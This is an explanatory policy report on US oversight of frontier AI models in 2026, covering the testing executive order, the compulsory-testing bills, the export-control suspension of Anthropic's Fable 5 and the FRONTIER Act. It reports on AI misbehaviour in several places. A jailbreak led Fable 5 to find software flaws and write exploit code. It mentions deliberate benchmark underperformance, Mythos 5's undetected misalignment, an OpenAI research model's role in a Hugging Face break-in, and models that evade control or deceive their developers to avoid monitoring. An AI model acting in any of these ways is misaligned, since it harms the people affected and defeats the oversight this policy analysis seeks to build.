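The US government tests some frontier models before their release, but only if the developer agrees. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June 2026, kept testing voluntary and gave the NSA the leading role. By early December, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would make testing compulsory. Most of them would also let officials keep a dangerous model off the market.

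The administration had been divided over the same question. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that two officials who wanted light regulation, David Sacks and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, pushed for the wording that rules out licensing.

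### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order's text, in the Federal Register, describes a process with five steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model. Nobody has to ask.
2. Agencies put the model through a classified benchmark, a set of tests of its hacking ability. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are responsible for designing it.
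3. The director of the NSA decides whether the model passes the threshold, after consulting CISA and White House officials.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get the model early, mainly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

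The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not from the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 June and to the public on 1 July, the government could have it from 2 May, 60 days before the public. But the order sets no minimum for either stage, so the developer could also offer the model to the government only a week before partners get it, and to partners only a day before the public release.

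The order also does not say what happens if the testers find something alarming. They can share their assessment with the developer and argue for a shorter list of partners, but they cannot use the order to stop a release. Its section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies therefore cannot cite that section as a legal basis for licensing, but Congress can still pass a licensing law. Agencies also keep their other powers, which the government soon used to make Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5.

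### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that on 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline, but it would not disclose what the framework contained. Officials went through it with companies the next day. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House did not intend to publish the framework, and only participating companies would see the details. The White House had still not released it on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

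The tests measure offensive cyber capability, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor expected the framework to resemble evaluations that were already under way. Nvidia sent staff to the August meetings, where officials and companies also discussed open-weight models. Outsiders still do not know how the government picks trusted partners, or whether allied governments can be among them.

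Keeping the benchmark's questions secret is easy to defend. If they leaked, a developer could train a model to fail them on purpose, and a rival state could learn which hacking skills American testers overlook. But these reasons hardly apply to the procedure, such as who is eligible, how long each stage takes and how a developer can contest a decision. The order requires a classified benchmark but not a secret framework. Semafor points out that a company left out of the briefings would have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. Smaller developers have complained too, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes critics' fear that officials may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

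The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank usually hostile to regulation, objects that the public will not learn the criteria, the companies covered or the reasoning behind any decision. Cato has argued that this approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, at least publishes what applicants must prove.

In June, officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model tests while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was still in force in November.

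### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to catch a mistake, so outsiders could not tell whether a threshold was too high and missed dangerous models, or too low and held up harmless ones.

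The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

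These centres would be good at finding technical errors, but they would be less independent than the proposal suggests because they work under contract to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. Publishing the criteria for partners is the easier reform, since it would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives their reports and makes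 sure the company fixes problems.

The accord covers more than the June order. Its monitoring applies during training as well as deployment, and covers biological and chemical threats and models that hack into systems in unintended ways. But it doesn't require companies to show their models to a government tester. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing, so one company could pass a much harder audit than another.

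It also creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding". At a Senate hearing the next day, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal answered that companies could choose to stop being morally bound, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has to work out what the federal government's role should be. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it alongside the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the director of the government's personnel office. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* reports that it has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities, so its report should come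 in about February 2027. Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion, as risk models in finance did, and told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, which quotes the interview, reports that Trump had not said what powers the force would have.

Its tone has since become firmer. By mid-October it was telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In early December it set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire their external auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report on the same talks, adds that companies are to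 set up their internal teams by the same date and that the oversight committee should meet by 31 January. These deadlines make a broken promise visible, which the original accord did not do, but they do not specify a penalty for breaking one.

### What a hacking test leaves out

A model can fall below the NSA's cyber threshold and still help someone make a pathogen. CAISI covers biological and chemical risks under its own voluntary agreements with developers, but it is small for that job. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI has had no permanent director since the summer, and two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

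Developers and the specialists they invite, such as SecureBio, do much of the other biological testing. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks.

It is harder to make anyone responsible for the risk that a model will act outside its instructions. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute both study it, but a cyber benchmark measures only whether a model can break into a system when told to, not whether it would do so unasked. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is no standard test even for simple agents. If an agent books a flight, older methods check only that it made the right booking and miss any serious mistake along the way.

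Another problem is that a compulsory review just before release would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release it. To cover such a model, a rule would have to extend to models that a developer uses only internally.

### The compulsory alternatives

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal would give the job of testing to the Energy Department, which already handles secret work on nuclear weapons. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, first introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal testing programme. Any that deployed a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. In September 2026 the senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol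 Hill* (Solender, 2026).

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would keep the NSA as the tester. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November. Before releasing a covered model, or a substantially modified version of one, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and explain its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

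Other proposals are closer to drug approval. A pharmaceutical company may not sell a new medicine until the FDA agrees that its trials show the medicine is safe and effective, so the medicine stays off the market if the agency makes no decision. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would similarly require approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to license the companies as well. Under her framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewable every ten years, and high-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities.

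| Scheme | Who tests | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies, if the developer agrees | Not under the order |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Energy Department | Yes, if the developer does not take part |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Yes, unless it misses its own deadline |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes |
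| MONITOR Act | Licensed private assessors | Yes, every advanced model needs approval |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Licensed private assessors | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| National AI Charter Act (framework) | Government test facilities | Yes, for high-risk systems |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills that appeared or changed around the start of December. The bill, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would have evaluators test models before internal use as well as public release, so it could have covered OpenAI's research model. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. By comparison, Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the June order, was eight months old when the draft came out.

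None of these proposals is close to becoming law. A Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner around the start of October (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Democrats are also well short of the two-thirds of both houses needed to override a veto from the president, who prefers self-policing.

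### Speed and staff

A single one-month delay only slightly reduces a developer's lead over foreign rivals, but repeated reviews are more of a burden. A company that finished a substantially new version every two months would always have one in a 60-day review, and would release each version just as the next was ready for review. The burden would depend heavily on what counts as a substantial modification. If a repair to a model's safeguards counted, customers would have the faulty version for longer while the repair was reviewed.

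Short tests can still be useful, since SecureBio found the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals within four days. Misbehaviour is harder to find quickly. Anthropic's checks before release missed the degree of misalignment in Mythos 5, and the company knew that model far better than a government team would after a month. The Congressional Research Service lists too short a review as one way the June order could miss risks.

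A deadline helps only if the government has enough staff to meet it. Suppose ten developers each submit four models a year, and the government has three teams that can each finish 12 reviews a year. The teams complete 36 of the 40 reviews. Under a rule like Gottheimer's, the other four models are released unreviewed. Under strict approval, they wait, and clearing them takes the three teams about 40 days while new submissions pile up. Understaffing therefore gives the public less protection under a rule like Gottheimer's and slows the industry under strict approval.

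Opponents of compulsory testing can fairly ask whether the government is ready for it. The June order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear who would do some of the technical work. Gottheimer argues that the government has to build this capacity because private testers lack the staff and security clearances to take the government's place. They also lack authority, since a company can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them.

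### Leverage over companies out of favour

Governments can misuse any power to hold back a product. Juan Londoño, an analyst at Cato, warned that the order's provision on trusted partners could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. Shortly before it announced Mythos Preview, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the decision.

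Londoño was criticising a voluntary scheme, so the criticism does not show that testing should stay voluntary. In some ways a voluntary scheme is easier to abuse than a compulsory one. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and creates no right that a company could enforce in court. An official who wanted to punish a developer could steer early access away from its preferred customers without giving a reason. A law could require published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal to a judge.

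A licensing law would also give officials much more power over companies. If officials choose partners unfairly, a company loses some goodwill and perhaps some sales, but if they unfairly refuse a license, its main product stays off the market while the courts decide. Gottheimer's deadline limits that power because officials could not hold up a model by never finishing the review, though they could still attach recommendations that were costly to carry out.

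### When a developer declines

Under the June order, a developer that declines to submit a model for testing faces no penalty, and the government may never learn whether the model would have crossed the threshold. The developers most willing to submit are probably also the most careful, so a voluntary scheme may test the models that least need testing. The Congressional Research Service warns of such gaps in coverage.

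In practice, a large American company may find it hard to refuse voluntary testing. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026) suggests that participation could become nearly compulsory because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Hashim and colleagues go further, describing the MONITOR Act's licensing as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach. If they are right, the companies that depend most on the federal government's goodwill already face many of the burdens of a licence without the published rules that would come with one, while developers that care less about that goodwill can ignore the scheme.

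Compulsory testing would close this gap for American developers if the penalty exceeded the profit from releasing early. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, or $30 million for releasing a month early, which a company with billions of dollars in sales might be willing to pay. No compulsory scheme would do much about a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights abroad, because American customers could download the model while its American competitors were still under review.

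## Can the government stop a model with the powers it already has?

Ten days after President Trump signed an order that kept testing voluntary, his administration used existing export controls to force one of Anthropic's frontier models off the market. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had used a different power against Anthropic by labelling it a supply chain risk. Anthropic lost customers as a result, but the label did not stop the release of a model.

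### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on it needed a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply.

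The letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It says the government had given the company only verbal evidence.

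Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no capability that weaker models lacked. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the jailbreak might allow more than one demonstration showed, but the government has published no evidence of anything worse. According to Anthropic, the government's testers at CAISI agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong, though CAISI had by then stopped publishing its reports.

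On 26 June the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

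### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work. The company made four broader commitments to the government:

- to give it earlier access to important new models and their safeguards
- to tell it quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse
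- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry

Some of this built on work Anthropic was already doing with federal agencies. But the order of 2 June asked developers to offer early access voluntarily, and Anthropic expanded its offer while the government was keeping the company's best public model off the market. The export order gave officials bargaining power that they lacked under the voluntary scheme.

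Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale would at least give officials and companies specific criteria to debate, although the companies drafting it have a commercial interest in how it rates their products.

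### How access can count as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of software and technology as well as goods. Under the department's regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country, even if nothing leaves the United States.

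Suppose an Indian engineer works in San Francisco on a temporary visa. If her employer gives her controlled source code, it has exported the code to India, even if neither she nor the code leaves California. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

The department normally announces new controls in a public rule. It can act faster by privately sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to have a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

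Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department relied partly on a military intelligence regulation that covers users from a fixed set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The department did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would enable, or why a rule about those countries should keep a Canadian student from using Fable 5. It also cited a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

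### What did Anthropic export?

Anthropic's customers abroad get answers from its models but not the weights. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might regard as the export.

| Possible export | Who would lose access | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who work with them directly | Few, since weights are clearly technology |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for them | The letter controlled the models, not particular answers |
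| Use of the running model | Every foreign user | Using a service may not "release" any technology |

Only the third covers what the department did. Harvard Law Review doubts that it fits the regulations, under which potential access to technology alone does not count as a release. The department has also treated cloud computing, in which customers use a company's computers over the internet, as a service outside these controls. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This is moderate evidence that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it, but only moderate, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about what existing law covers.

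The department's best answer is probably that enough access to a model transfers some of its technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because distillation has already happened across millions of exchanges. Still, the risk of distillation would justify limits on bulk use better than a ban on a foreigner asking one question.

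The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, which might have given Anthropic another defence. Another company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left a judge little practical reason to decide whether using a hosted model is an export.

### The request to OpenAI

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. OpenAI said this kind of oversight should not become the default.

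The request to OpenAI weakens the suspicion that the government was simply punishing Anthropic. That suspicion had some support when the export order came out, because officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking skills, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But by the end of the month, OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, faced limits too. The government still treated the two companies unequally, sending OpenAI a request and Anthropic a binding order. If Sacks's account is right, though, Anthropic had already turned down a request.

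Asking a company to limit a model's release avoids the legal doubts about hosted models, since the company can do so for any reason. But it is hard to call the company's choice free when the government has just shut down a competitor's model. A request also leaves little for a court to review.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In March 2025, the Pentagon began using a version of Claude made for national security work. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

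The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth objected to a supplier having a veto over the armed forces. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

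More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even activity unrelated to defence. Formal notices under two procurement laws followed on 4 March.

The Pentagon gave its justification in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it had demanded a role in approving operations, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier who keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for commanders.

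Anthropic answered that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. Its two restrictions were contract terms it had no technical means to enforce, and it had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government later dropped its claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged new version.

That fear has some basis, since tests can miss a model's hidden tendencies, as Anthropic's own checks on Mythos 5 did. But the same danger exists with every developer, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. That left only the claim that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted. Michael undermined that claim the day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, when he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

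### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. That law did not allow Hegseth to make contractors cut all ties with the company. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

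On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the two judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. They said they did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the other law.

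The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and prevent contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This is a strong point for AI companies, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The petition was still pending two days later. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would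 probably grant it, because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

A designation like this puts heavy pressure on a developer. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. But the designation works through the government's buying power, so it would do little to a developer with few military customers, and the public could still use the model.

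### Are these powers enough?

The export order is the better evidence that existing powers suffice. Anthropic disabled both models less than seven hours after receiving the letter, whereas a decision under most of the testing bills would take weeks. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a commentary by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the case that the system worked as designed. In this view, if officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later, because a mistaken 18-day suspension may do much less harm than failing to act on a real danger.

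The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, replies that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a port where officials can inspect a shipment. This objection is good for software that people can download but poor for Fable 5, because Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint and the order took effect within hours.

A more serious weakness is that the order stopped the models only because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. A developer that checked every customer's passport could obey the same order and keep serving Americans, including American criminals. Such an order also would not stop American employees from running a dangerous model inside the company, as in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The government can now stop foreign access quickly, but that is only part of what it would need in an emergency.

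The order was also opaque. The public learned its legal basis from a leaked letter, and other developers could not tell what kind of jailbreak would bring the same response. Anthropic warned that treating every narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would halt new releases across the industry. That is probably right, since no developer can prevent all jailbreaks, but the government never said it would apply such a standard. Just Security argues that one-off private orders may be the only tool left to an administration that rejects broader safety rules.

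Courts offer limited protection against a mistaken order because the order does harm faster than they can rule on it. A California court granted Anthropic temporary relief from the Pentagon's measures in less than three weeks, but the appeals court in Washington took four weeks to refuse similar relief and 200 days from the first filing to decide the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges were reluctant to override the Pentagon during an active war. An export order that lasts 18 days may be over before any judge has ruled on it, and a later win would not restore a month of lost sales to the developer.

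Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Amodei had called for such a power days before the letter arrived, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should set standards and a procedure if the government is going to switch models on and off. A law creating an explicit emergency-order power could still let officials act within hours, then require them to give written reasons and defend the order at a prompt hearing. It would also let them suspend a model for Americans and foreigners alike without having to call its use an export.

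## Who should check the developers, and which developers should be covered?

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the House of Representatives, would replace improvised orders, like the one that took Fable 5 off the market, with a written procedure. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would also require frontier developers to report serious incidents, and the largest to publish safety frameworks and hire outsiders to check them. Private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), would do much of the checking.

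Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Rep. Lori Trahan's office published the remark in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise, but even there several supporters wanted changes.

### Three tiers of developer

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later retraining. The printed text gives the number as "10✖26", which is 260. This is presumably a typesetting error, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives 10^26.

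Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on the revenue and AI spending of a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. Each higher tier adds to the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
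| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain an IVO for continuing assessment |

A company must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. Three hypothetical developers, each with a model above the compute threshold, illustrate the effect.

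| Developer | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, which sells a coding assistant | $900 million | $3 billion | Large |
| Birch, a search and cloud company | $40 billion | $60 billion | Very large |
| Cedar, a research laboratory with hardly any customers | $30 million | $12 billion | Frontier developer only |

Cedar spends enough for the top tier but earns too little even for the middle one, so it doesn't need a published framework, an auditor or an IVO. If it uses its models only internally, it also doesn't have to publish reports on them, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others. It would still have to report serious incidents, and the government could issue an emergency order against it.

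This gap is strange in a law about catastrophic risk, because a model can escape its developer's control before anyone has paid to use it. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, may be an example. A blog post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, values SSI at $32 billion and expects the bill to reveal what the company has been doing. The bill would do so only if SSI's revenue passed $50 million or SSI released a frontier model.

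Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defends the tiers as a way of "focusing only on the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is a good reason to spare a start-up the cost of an audit, but not to spare Cedar, which can afford one.

Anthropic's own proposal would cover Cedar. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that it applies to developers of very large models that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. If Obernolte and Trahan replaced "and" with "or" in their own bill, they would also need to raise its revenue threshold, because any frontier developer with $50 million of revenue in three years would then count as large, however little it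 spent.

### Is training compute a good trigger?

A threshold based on training compute is cheaper to apply and harder to dispute than any other trigger for regulation. A developer plans its computing budget before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. Officials can check the amount of computing it reports against records of chips and electricity, without judging how dangerous the model is.

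But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes rougher over time. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.6 times a year, as Epoch AI estimated, they will be nearly 100 times larger in three years, and a model at 10^26 operations will be unremarkable but still covered by the law. Meanwhile, if better training methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a hacking skill that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take 5 × 10^25 in two years, and a new model with that skill could fall outside the law.

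Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, makes this worse. The bill counts the operations used to train and retrain a model but does not mention those used to train the model it learned from, so a company could copy much of a frontier model's ability and stay below the threshold. The bill also covers only general-purpose models, which leaves out specialised biological design tools of any size. Biden's 2023 order had a separate, much lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

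The bill lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. The department can therefore stop covering harmless models, but it would have to wait for Congress if the thresholds missed a dangerous one. Missing a dangerous model could do far more harm than covering a harmless one, since the lowest tier's duties are light and the financial tests keep small companies out of the higher tiers. Congress could let officials lower the compute threshold after public consultation, perhaps down to a set minimum.

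The main alternative is to regulate models by capability, as the June executive order does with the NSA's hacking benchmark. This measures the danger more directly, but the government has to test a model to find out whether the rules apply, and by then the developer may have been using it internally for weeks. The result also depends on which abilities the testers look for.

Spending and company size are even less informative about a particular model, but they are useful for deciding which organisations need supervision. A rule that applies to a whole company also covers models the company never releases, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment praised the FRONTIER Act for this reason, saying outside evaluation would give insight into "labs-as-entities and their internal deployments".

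### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
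- evaded the control of its developer or user

A large developer must explain in its framework how it tests for such risks, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the weights. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. Each year an auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, and the developer would publish the findings with sensitive details removed.

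The maximum fine for breaking these rules is $1 million per violation per day. Birch's revenue is about $36.5 million a day, so the maximum daily fine for one violation equals about 40 minutes of revenue. The same fine would exceed Alder's entire daily revenue of about $820,000. A cap that rose with revenue would put more equal pressure on the two companies.

All frontier developers, including Cedar, would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The earlier draft of the bill allowed 15 days, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. These incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If people are in imminent danger, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

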